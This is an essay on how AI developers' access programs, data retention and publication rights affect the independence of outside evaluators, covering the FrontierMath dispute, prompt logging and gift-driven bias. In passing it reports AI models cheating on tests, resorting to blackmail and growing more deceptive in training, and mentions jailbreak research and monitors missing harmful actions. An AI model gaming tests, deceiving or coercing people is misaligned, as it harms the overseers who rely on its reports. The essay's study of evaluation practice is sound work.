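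Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission*, a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that they should not be a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it. They also depended on Meta's staff to explain how the company's systems worked, and they couldn't ask about things they didn't know existed.

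A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data, they found that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by roughly a quarter. The control group's algorithm was therefore unusually good at filtering out misinformation during part of the feed experiment.

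Suppose Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows four untrustworthy posts in every hundred and a chronological feed shows five. The algorithm then reduces untrustworthy posts by one per hundred. If emergency measures temporarily lower the algorithm's figure to three, a study done in those weeks would appear to show a reduction of two, twice the usual benefit. A reader could easily conclude that the algorithm protects people from misinformation more than it normally does.

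Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that their paper had already warned that the findings might have differed with another algorithm or at another time. This is a fair answer to the charge of error, since their estimate can be right for those months. It is less helpful to people who read Meta's commentary, or a news story about it, and took the result as a fact about Facebook in general.

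Meta benefited from this without needing a veto. It had publicly acknowledged taking emergency measures, but only its own staff knew exactly what had changed in the feed, when it changed and how much difference it made. The academics could not get that knowledge from having the final say over the text. Evaluators inside AI companies face the same difficulty, which is a strong reason to let them talk to employees the company hasn't chosen.

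### When a developer should see a report first

Developers still have good reasons to read a report before publication. An evaluator may not realize that a detail is sensitive. For example, a chart of how fast a model's scores rose during training could help a rival guess how much computing power went into the model. The developer is much more likely to notice this, so an evaluator would be reckless to publish without asking. But this is a reason to remove only the chart, and the report can still include the finding that the model became more deceptive during training.

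Evaluators also make mistakes. Suppose one finds that a monitoring system missed 40% of harmful actions, without realizing that half of the system's logs were on another server. Someone at the company could correct this in an afternoon, before the figure is published. However, the company can send corrections without having a right to approve the findings. If the evaluator disagrees, both can publish their reasons.

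OpenAI did something similar when outsiders corrected its own work. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. An evaluator could do the same with a developer's corrections, so that readers could see whether the company had fixed facts or softened conclusions.

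The case for delaying publication is strongest when a report describes a flaw that criminals could use. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a public model help with cyberattacks, publishing it immediately would put people at risk. Security researchers, who have faced this problem with ordinary software for decades, commonly tell the company privately and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline prevents the company from postponing publication forever.

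This practice is harder to apply to AI models, because a developer may need more than 90 days to fix a weakness that comes from training. The evaluator could still publish on time that the model has a serious weakness, but keep the prompt that triggers it private until the developer has dealt with it. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include "publication and responsible disclosure periods", so OpenAI seems to have a similar practice in mind. Those periods could protect users or the company's reputation, depending on whether they end on a fixed date or only when OpenAI is ready.

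## What developers learn from how researchers use their models

When a researcher uses a closed model, the prompts and test questions go to the developer's servers, so the developer can find out what outsiders are studying before it sees a draft report. The developer's terms determine how long it keeps the prompts and questions and what it may do with them.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a psychologist uses OpenAI credits to study whether a model encourages delusions. The psychologist writes 200 messages from imaginary users and sends them through the API. OpenAI returns 200 replies and, by default, logs both the messages and the replies to look for abuse. The FAQ for OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives no separate rules about data, so the ordinary API terms presumably apply.

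OpenAI explains those terms in its guide for API customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* covers the equivalent rules for Claude, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Data logging and sharing* cover those for Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it train on API data? | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission | Not on paid use, unless the customer shares it |
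| How long does it keep prompts and replies? | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | 30 days for its newest models; not by default for others | 55 days in abuse logs |
| When may it keep them longer? | When the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people | Up to two years if its safety systems flag them | When the customer saves them in a dataset |

Anthropic's exception for flagged material matters most to safety researchers. Someone who spends a month trying to jailbreak Claude will set off the safety systems far more often than a company that uses it to summarize invoices. Anthropic may therefore keep the most sensitive research the longest.

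Some of OpenAI's features store data until the customer deletes it. One is the evaluation service, which runs tests on a model and marks the answers. Marking many of these tests requires the answer key, so the key is stored on OpenAI's servers too.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let the company use unpaid users' prompts and the model's replies to improve its products, and allowed human reviewers to read them. Stricter terms applied to paying users and to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

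A developer learns something from a researcher's account even if it never reads the prompts. OpenAI collects usage statistics separately from the content of conversations, and Google's 2024 terms listed prompt length and how often a prompt triggered a safety filter. A company could tell from such figures that a university lab had started sending thousands of short requests every night and that the filter was blocking a third of them.

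### Free use in exchange for data

OpenAI and Google also offer free or discounted use to customers who share their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organizations can get up to 1 million free tokens (pieces of words) a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. In return, OpenAI can use the shared prompts and replies to study usage, measure the quality of its models and train future ones. Google's Contributor Tier discounts some models by up to 50% on similar terms.

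These schemes are open to customers in general, but they are an obvious alternative to an access program for a researcher without much money. The researcher shares data instead of submitting a proposal, and doesn't have to wait for the next quarterly review.

OpenAI lets customers who share their evaluations with it run up to seven a week for free, and it may use what they share in training. A poorly funded independent lab could save money by giving OpenAI the test it uses to judge OpenAI's models. OpenAI warns customers not to share anything confidential and lets them share some projects while keeping others private, so a careful lab can use the free tokens for routine work and pay for its private tests.

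### Why researchers' prompts are worth more

Most users who get a wrong answer don't notice, or they rephrase the question and move on. A pharmacologist who tests a model on 200 questions about drug doses knows the right answers, and may ask each question in five ways to see which wordings cause errors. Anyone who read those 1,000 prompts and replies would learn that the model fails and under what conditions. A developer would otherwise have to pay experts to produce the same records.

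Researchers also invent methods, such as new kinds of jailbreaks, which may appear in a developer's logs months before the paper comes out. Scientists who use a model in their daily work show the developer what expert customers want from it and where they give up.

Anthropic asks researchers directly how they use its models. Under the rules of its AI for Science program, recipients of credits take part in surveys and interviews. Anthropic may keep and analyze the transcripts and publish anonymized findings. This is ordinary market research, and recipients agree to it in advance.

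Developers learn from applications about work that nobody has started yet. OpenAI asks applicants for their research question and how they plan to use its products. Anthropic gets so many applications for its safety credits that it can probably see where the field is heading sooner than a journal editor can. It also learns from the proposals it rejects. Its AI for Science rules require applicants to acknowledge that Anthropic may already have developed something similar or identical, and to give up any claims that result from the similarity. Such clauses protect a company whose staff had the idea first, but they also leave applicants with little recourse if their idea turns up in a product.

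A broker that chose the researchers would keep the developer from seeing the rejected proposals, but not from seeing the prompts of the researchers it accepted.

### How a private test leaks

Suppose an evaluator has 100 private test items that check whether a model lies about having finished a task. The model fails 30. The developer finds the items in its logs and trains the model on them until it passes all 100. The evaluator repeats the test a month later and reports that the problem is gone.

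The items were only a sample of the situations in which the model might lie. If the model has learned 100 correct answers and little else, its measured failure rate has fallen from 30% to zero, but it might still fail 28 out of 100 fresh items, so the rate users experience would have barely changed. The training might instead have made the model more honest in general, in which case it would do well on fresh items too. The old test can't distinguish between these outcomes.

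Twenty new items are enough to expose crude memorization. A model that still fails 28% of the time has a 72% chance of passing any one item, so its chance of passing all 20 is 0.72 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 700. Measuring a small improvement would take hundreds of items.

The damage from a leak also depends on the kind of test. The log of a mathematics test contains the questions and the model's attempts, so the developer would still have to work out the correct answers. But if the evaluator uses another of the developer's models to grade the attempts, the log also contains the answer key. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the right answer is nearly always to refuse, so the questions alone are enough to train on.

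A developer can also spoil a test without training on it. Suppose it runs ten experimental versions of a model on the 100 items and continues with the one that scores best. Part of that version's lead will come from luck on those items, so its score will overstate how good it is.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems private so that developers couldn't train on them. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them into shared online editors. One commenter at the time thought the only remaining danger was that companies might retrieve the questions from their API logs, and considered that unlikely.

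On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper, dated the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about this support. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

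Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell every contributor that some AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted it had not done so systematically.

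OpenAI had obtained the problems by buying them, not through the API logs that some people had worried about. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that nobody could check a verbal promise not to train on the problems, and that such a promise still allowed OpenAI to use them to compare experimental models. Besiroglu answered that AI companies benefit greatly from tests their models have never seen. This is true, because a company that misjudges its own models makes bad decisions, but the company also wants high scores to promote a launch.

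Epoch had not finished the 50-problem set when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed. The gap is a good reason to distrust scores that companies announce themselves, but poor evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the test, since a model that had memorized the solutions would probably have scored higher than 10%.

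Later results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and withheld the questions and solutions for some of them from OpenAI. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did in two attempts.

| Tier 4 problems | Number | Solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has the solutions | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Epoch holds them back | 20 | 5 | 25% |

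If OpenAI had trained on its 28 problems, the model should have done better on those. There is no sign of cheating, though eight solved problems are too few to be sure, and the held-back ones may be easier. Epoch could make this comparison only because it had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI has since built a different kind of benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which it alone owns and which it built with money from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The problems had no known solution when Epoch chose them, so there were no answers to leak, and a computer program checks each proposed solution. Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, although so far only OpenAI has. A developer could use them to improve its models until one solved a problem, but that would be hard to call cheating because the solution would be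 new mathematics.

The FrontierMath dispute concerned a commissioned benchmark, not an access program. Neither the dispute nor the published program terms are evidence that a developer has exploited the data of researchers in its access programs. But such misuse would be hard for outsiders to detect, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Ways to keep a test from the developer

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve. OpenAI has given it to outside evaluators "where needed" during tests of unreleased models. This protects the evaluators' test items but not their findings, which went to OpenAI for approval under its 2025 contract terms.

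Researchers who get zero retention lose some useful tools. OpenAI doesn't offer it for fine-tuning, the evaluation service or large batches of requests, so an evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model has to leave the training data on OpenAI's servers at least until the job is done. Anthropic doesn't offer it for batches or the service that runs Claude agents on Anthropic's own infrastructure. It is also unavailable by default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which are the ones evaluators most want to test. Evaluators also have to trust that the developer deleted the data.

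A held-out test requires less trust, because the evaluator keeps some items back for later. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), accepts that evaluators may withhold test sets for this reason. But good items are expensive. One LessWrong commenter roughly guessed from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Items also lose value with use, since testing a closed model means sending it the question. For the Tier 4 comparison, Epoch's staff had to enter the problems by hand into the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI, because none of the three models was available through an API at first.

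Keeping the problems secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the problems had been public, thousands of mathematicians could have pointed out the errors sooner.

A broker could also run the tests on its own servers, so the questions never reach the developer. The US standards agency NIST has a platform called AITE that evaluates models on "blind" data, starting with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). A broker needs only computing power to test an open-weight model this way, but the developer of a closed model would have to put the weights on someone else's machines, and few developers will accept that risk for a better test.

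Many customers already use AI models through cloud companies. A broker could do the same, but it could keep its tests private only on models whose developers allow it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting under which it neither stores prompts nor shares them with the model's developer. If the developer requires prompts to be stored, AWS blocks requests made under that setting.

### What developers need the logs for

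Developers have a good reason to insist on keeping some data, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this reason for its 30-day retention rule. For example, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can split the job into 50 requests that each look harmless, and a developer that deleted every prompt immediately would miss the pattern. A researcher's account could also be useful cover for an attacker.

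However, detecting misuse doesn't require training on the data. According to a comment quoted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic pledged not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. This protects the pharmacologist's questions about drug doses fairly well, but it protects a jailbreak researcher's work less, because improving the filters that block jailbreaks is clearly related to safety.

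Anthropic is introducing an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring continues but customers can keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. It is meant for businesses with strict privacy obligations, but it would also suit a university or another broker that holds access for researchers. The developer could still look for signs of an attack without keeping its own collection of researchers' tests.

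To fix a flaw, the developer's engineers need to see the prompts that cause it. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on weaknesses in its models and asks researchers to report security problems immediately. Researchers can share failed prompts without giving up the whole test. If a model fails 30 items, an evaluator could send the developer ten and withhold the other 20, running those under zero retention if possible. If the next version of the model passes 18 of those 20, the developer has probably fixed the flaw. If it passes only two, the developer has probably just patched the ten examples.

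## Goodwill, gifts and dependence

A researcher who accepts free access also enters a relationship with the developer. Suppose a linguist uses $1,000 of OpenAI credits to test a model in Swahili, and it does badly. Nobody at OpenAI has asked for a favorable paper, but the linguist feels grateful and calls the results "a promising start". The award is also on the linguist's CV, where it looks better if people think well of OpenAI. The next project will need more credits, so the linguist may not want to annoy the company.

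Gratitude, reputation by association and dependence can all push the linguist toward favoring the developer. Gratitude requires some warmth toward the company, while dependence can influence even a researcher who dislikes the company. Reputation by association benefits the developer even if the researcher's work doesn't change.

### What a free meal does

The best evidence on small gifts comes from medicine, because the US government publishes data on drug companies' payments to doctors and on doctors' prescriptions. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) linked the two for 279,669 doctors. It covered four brand-name drugs that had alternatives in the same class. Of the 63,524 payments connected with these drugs, 95% were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

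Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed that drug more often than other doctors did. DeJong and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the number of prescriptions for the promoted drug, divided by the number for its alternatives, was twice as high among doctors who had received a meal as among those who had not.

| Drug | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio for one meal | Share if the odds rose that much |
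|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the average share already includes doctors who received meals. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

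DeJong and colleagues describe this as an association, not a cause. Drug companies have good reason to invite doctors who already like their products, and those doctors have more reason to accept. Even if the meals did change prescriptions, the reason may be a sales pitch heard over lunch rather than gratitude.

Researchers later tried to separate influence from selection. In *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) studied cancer doctors' use of several drugs, including denosumab, which some prostate cancer patients received against guidelines. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, this use was 17.5 percentage points higher when the doctor had taken money from the manufacturer in the past year. The median amount was $63. But when Mitchell and colleagues compared the same doctors at times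 with and without recent payments, the gap shrank to 7.4 points. For a group of drugs that stimulate white blood cells, it shrank from 5.8 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

Much of the difference therefore came from which doctors the companies paid. The remaining 7.4 points are harder to dismiss, although a doctor could have become interested in denosumab at about the time the payments began. The timing of payments is some evidence against that explanation. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) found that prescribing of a cancer drug rose 4% in the year after a payment. The rise began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year, a pattern that growing professional interest doesn't usually produce. Patients' survival did not improve. An earlier study of prescription drugs, *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*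 (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021), also found a rise just after payment, but little effect on the quality of the drugs that doctors chose.

A $1,000 credit is worth more than 50 of these meals, so it could be large enough to matter. However, researchers publish under their own names and other people can check their work, whereas few people ever look at a single prescription. Gratitude probably has the most influence when a researcher has several defensible choices, such as which of two similar models to study, or whether to call a result "mixed" or "poor". It seems much less likely to make someone hide a serious flaw.

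### Borrowed credibility

Companies that test their own products have trouble persuading people that the results are honest. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts on AI safety and ethics, a policy manager at a nonprofit pointed out that AI companies have business incentives to make their models look robust. Another participant said that companies should be "more academic" if they want their research to be rigorous. A company can gain some academic credibility by supporting people who already have it.

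The tobacco industry did this for decades. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how the industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. In a 1990 Mississippi trial over the harm done by cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. The list could help the defense even if none of those institutions had spoken in favor of tobacco.

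Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, use the term "performative collaboration" for partnerships that serve a company's aims more than they serve science. One of their examples is Social Science One, through which Facebook promised data to academics after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' information. The researchers waited almost two years for the data, and several papers came out before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that Facebook intended this. But a company gets favorable news coverage when it announces a partnership, long before anyone knows whether the research is good.

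AI developers get this kind of publicity too. When OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for academics in July 2026, it named the Institute for Advanced Study and the École normale supérieure as early participants and described the work of several scientists who use its products. This is ordinary marketing, but a university that has publicly linked its name to a developer's will be embarrassed if the developer has a scandal, so its administrators have a reason not to encourage research that might cause one.

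Such reluctance is very hard to prove. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its funding from industry and had stayed largely quiet about ethical issues that its funders raised. They concede that the funding may not be the reason. Researchers don't comment on most issues, usually because they are working on something else.

### How common the ties are

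*The Grey Hoodie Project* also counted how many computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had taken money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla searched faculty websites and CVs and could determine the funding of 149 people. Of these, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from such a company at some point. Among those who had published on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 of 33 (58%). It rose to 32 of 33 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate school.

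These figures date from 2020 and come from four elite universities, where industry money is probably more plentiful than elsewhere. Another 118 faculty members had published too little information to classify. If none of them had taken company money, the 52% would fall to 29%. The share among AI faculty in general was 58% (48 of 83), the same as among AI ethics faculty. So the count shows that scholars of AI ethics often had ties to the industry, but not that companies sought them out more than other AI researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that repeated contact with a funder's views can influence people even if the funder doesn't intend it, and they do not claim that these companies intended to influence anyone.

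A newer and much larger study found less corporate funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the papers. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one fully counts a professor who took a single corporate grant in 20 years, while most of that professor's papers would not count in the newer one. Acknowledgments give only a lower bound on funding, and the data end in 2022, before much of the growth in AI access programs.

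Acknowledgments can miss many ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals against public records of funding, employment and collaboration. Readers could have spotted a tie to a social media company in 20% of the papers, but the records revealed recent ties in 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties. Many of these ties were collaborations with company employees, which authors may not consider a conflict.

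The most-supported tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of support from each company. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or picked researchers who already had suitable ones. The concentration of support suggests that counting the researchers with company ties doesn't fully capture their influence, because a few people with long relationships can shape a field in which most researchers have none.

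Credits may be even easier to overlook than grants, since no money reaches the researcher. Some disclosure forms now cover them. The one in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes free access to models or computing power as well as funding. Its authors reported no help from AI companies. A Swiss public grant paid for their API use, which cost about $70.

### A supply that can stop

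Researchers can spend most grants with any supplier, but they can use credits only with the developer that issued them, and only while it keeps their account open. The credits in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program expire and can't move with the researcher, and OpenAI doesn't top them up. A researcher who runs out has to apply again and can describe the work done so far, so someone whose first study embarrassed OpenAI would have to ask OpenAI to support the second.

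OpenAI's FAQ for the program covers what to do if "my account got banned because of the research I was doing". Recipients get no exemption from the usage policies, so one part of the company can approve a project and another can suspend the account used for it.

A suspension can harm a research team far more than the loss of its unused credits. Suppose a team has spent two years testing one family of models, and a journal's reviewers ask it to repeat an experiment. If its account is suspended, the team can't run the extra tests even if it offers to pay for them, as it could if it had only run out of credits. The suspension may also stop unrelated projects and prevent a graduate student from finishing a thesis.

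Developers can withdraw access without meaning to punish anyone. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies gave researchers extensive data through their APIs, but they began to cut back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta later shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on, and X ended its affordable academic access. Researchers lost access whether they had praised the platforms or criticized them. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

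That history may be one reason researchers are cautious. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that some who use an official API may hesitate to publish studies based on data they collected without permission, in case they lose the API too. The company wouldn't have to threaten them if it could cut off their access and they had no way to replace it.

### Suspended accounts and self-censorship

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often.

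They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were reasonable. They describe only one case, that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's model could produce images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

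The evidence on self-censorship comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with other researchers in the field. Some waited to see whether a company punished someone else before trying similar work themselves. Others picked milder topics, such as attacks that produce offensive text instead of images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish.

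These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how common the problem is. Longpre and colleagues note that their sample left out people who had been deterred from safety research altogether, which would make the problem look smaller. But the participants wanted legal protection, so they had a reason to emphasize the dangers. OpenAI also often enforced its rules loosely, according to the same paper, so some researchers may have been more afraid than the risk warranted.

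Longpre and colleagues also argue that access programs can't solve the problem, because a company that decides who may test its models can favor people who share its values. Researchers they spoke with had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in. Applicants without such contacts sometimes heard nothing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have had too few staff to handle the applications. But researchers who believe that friends of the company do better have a reason to stay friendly, whether or not the belief is true.

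They proposed a safe harbor from lawsuits and account suspensions for researchers who obey the law, respect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly. A promise not to sue would do little for a researcher whose account had been suspended. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies could promise not to retaliate against people who find weaknesses.

Developers have adopted only some of this. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, although the authors thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as looking for ways to break into accounts, and they alone decided who was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

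In 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organizations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The exemptions could also protect researchers' accounts, depending on how a company applies them.

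Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programs. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, tells researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a flaw in a login page, which one successful attempt can prove, but it would be a poor rule for studying a model's behavior. A researcher needs many attempts to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

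### Where research access meets sales

Some programs also connect researchers with a company's sales operation. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, which answer in more detail on subjects that could help either medicine or weapons but still refuse requests related to weaponization. OpenAI offers the program only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and they request an application through their account representative.

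There is a decent safety argument for dealing with institutions. A university or drug company can have biosafety officers and secure laboratories, and a contract makes it clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. But an organization could sign a contract for safe research without being a customer. A small nonprofit that wants to check whether the less restricted models reveal too much may have excellent experts, but it can't get access without a service agreement, while the institutions that can are OpenAI's customers.

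ChatGPT for Academic Researchers reaches far more people. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would give 100,000 researchers free use of its advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, through 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators, who count toward the 100,000, so as few as 20,000 applicants could fill the program.

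OpenAI had reduced the offer by late November. According to its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, newly approved researchers get three seats on the ordinary Plus plan for up to 12 months, one for themselves and two for collaborators. Earlier recipients keep their original terms. A lab that had planned its work around the July announcement and applied in November would have had to adjust, although three free seats are still useful and OpenAI is entitled to change what it gives away.

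OpenAI's help page accurately calls the free year a "promotional period". By the end of it, a lab may have built its data analysis around ChatGPT and trained its students to use it, so paying will often be easier than switching. The July announcement also directed universities to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions. The program isn't deceptive, since researchers can see that they are getting a free trial, but OpenAI can expect to gain customers even if it learns nothing from the research.

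A program this large may put less pressure on individuals than a small one. OpenAI can hardly keep track of the opinions of 100,000 people, and recipients who know that thousands of others have the same offer have little reason to feel favored. But the November terms cover only the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science, and not psychology, economics, sociology or law, so many of the people who study how AI affects society are ineligible.

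### Critical work on free credits

The strongest argument for credits is that some research would not happen without them. Even Longpre and colleagues praise subsidized credits, although they don't consider access programs an adequate substitute for independent access. A $70 study needs no sponsor at most universities, but a test that covers dozens of languages and many models can cost far more. A researcher who can't afford that test doesn't give up an independent version of it by accepting credits.

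Recipients also publish unwelcome findings. METR has used large amounts of free credit from developers but still reported that an OpenAI model cheated on tests and that Anthropic's evidence for a safety claim was inadequate. Anthropic's paid fellows helped show that models could resort to blackmail. Free access therefore doesn't always keep recipients silent. These examples are limited evidence about the typical recipient, because METR's reputation depends on its willingness to criticize, and several developers want its help. A graduate student with one small award and hopes of a job in the industry is in a weaker position to criticize.

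A better test than collecting examples would be to follow the same AI scholars before, during and after they receive credits. Mitchell and colleagues tracked cancer doctors in this way. If a scholar's papers about a developer became gentler only while the credits lasted, selection could not easily explain the change. If the papers stayed equally critical throughout, developers could reasonably say that credits win them little loyalty. Researchers would need to know who received credits and when, and the developers have the complete lists. Without those lists, researchers could identify some recipients from acknowledgments, but in the social media research, acknowledgments and other disclosures revealed fewer than half of the papers with ties.

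## What independence requires, and designs that reduce developer control

Nobody can directly check whether free credits softened a researcher's conclusions. Medicine has the same problem with doctors and drug companies, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson explained how to deal with it in his 1993 article *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*.

### Why nobody has to prove bad intent

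Thompson separated a professional's primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is what the job is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. Secondary interests, such as money or reputation, are usually legitimate and become a problem only when they carry too much weight in a professional decision. A conflict of interest is a situation in which that tends to happen, so a doctor can have one without ever having made a biased decision.

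For this reason, applying conflict-of-interest rules to someone isn't an accusation. The rules rest only on the assumptions that outsiders usually can't tell a biased judgment from an honest one, and that removing a temptation in advance is easier than investigating motives afterward. They also protect public confidence, which can suffer even if every judgment was sound.

In Thompson's account, a secondary interest is more likely to distort a professional's decision if the interest is large, if the relationship is long and close, and if the professional has a lot of discretion. The distortion does more harm if many people depend on the decision and few can check it. By these measures, a linguist with $1,000 of credits has a mild conflict of interest. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices and judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe has a serious one, even without pay,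 because the evaluator can't do the work if the developer withdraws access.

Thompson's remedies range from disclosing the interest to giving it up. An evaluator can't give up access, but someone other than the developer could decide who gets it and on what terms.

Thompson's account suggests a test for each benefit a developer gets from an access program, though it is not an established standard. The test is whether the developer would still get the benefit if someone else chose the researchers, the topics and what is published. A developer that wants flattering papers would not, but one that wants outsiders to find flaws in its models would, since a flaw is just as useful to its engineers whoever picked the researcher.

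Failing the test doesn't make a benefit improper. A company would lose some of its hiring advantage if a broker chose its fellows, but this matters little to the public unless people rely on the fellows' work to judge whether the company is safe.

### What current standards demand

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations that test AI or study its risks. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025.

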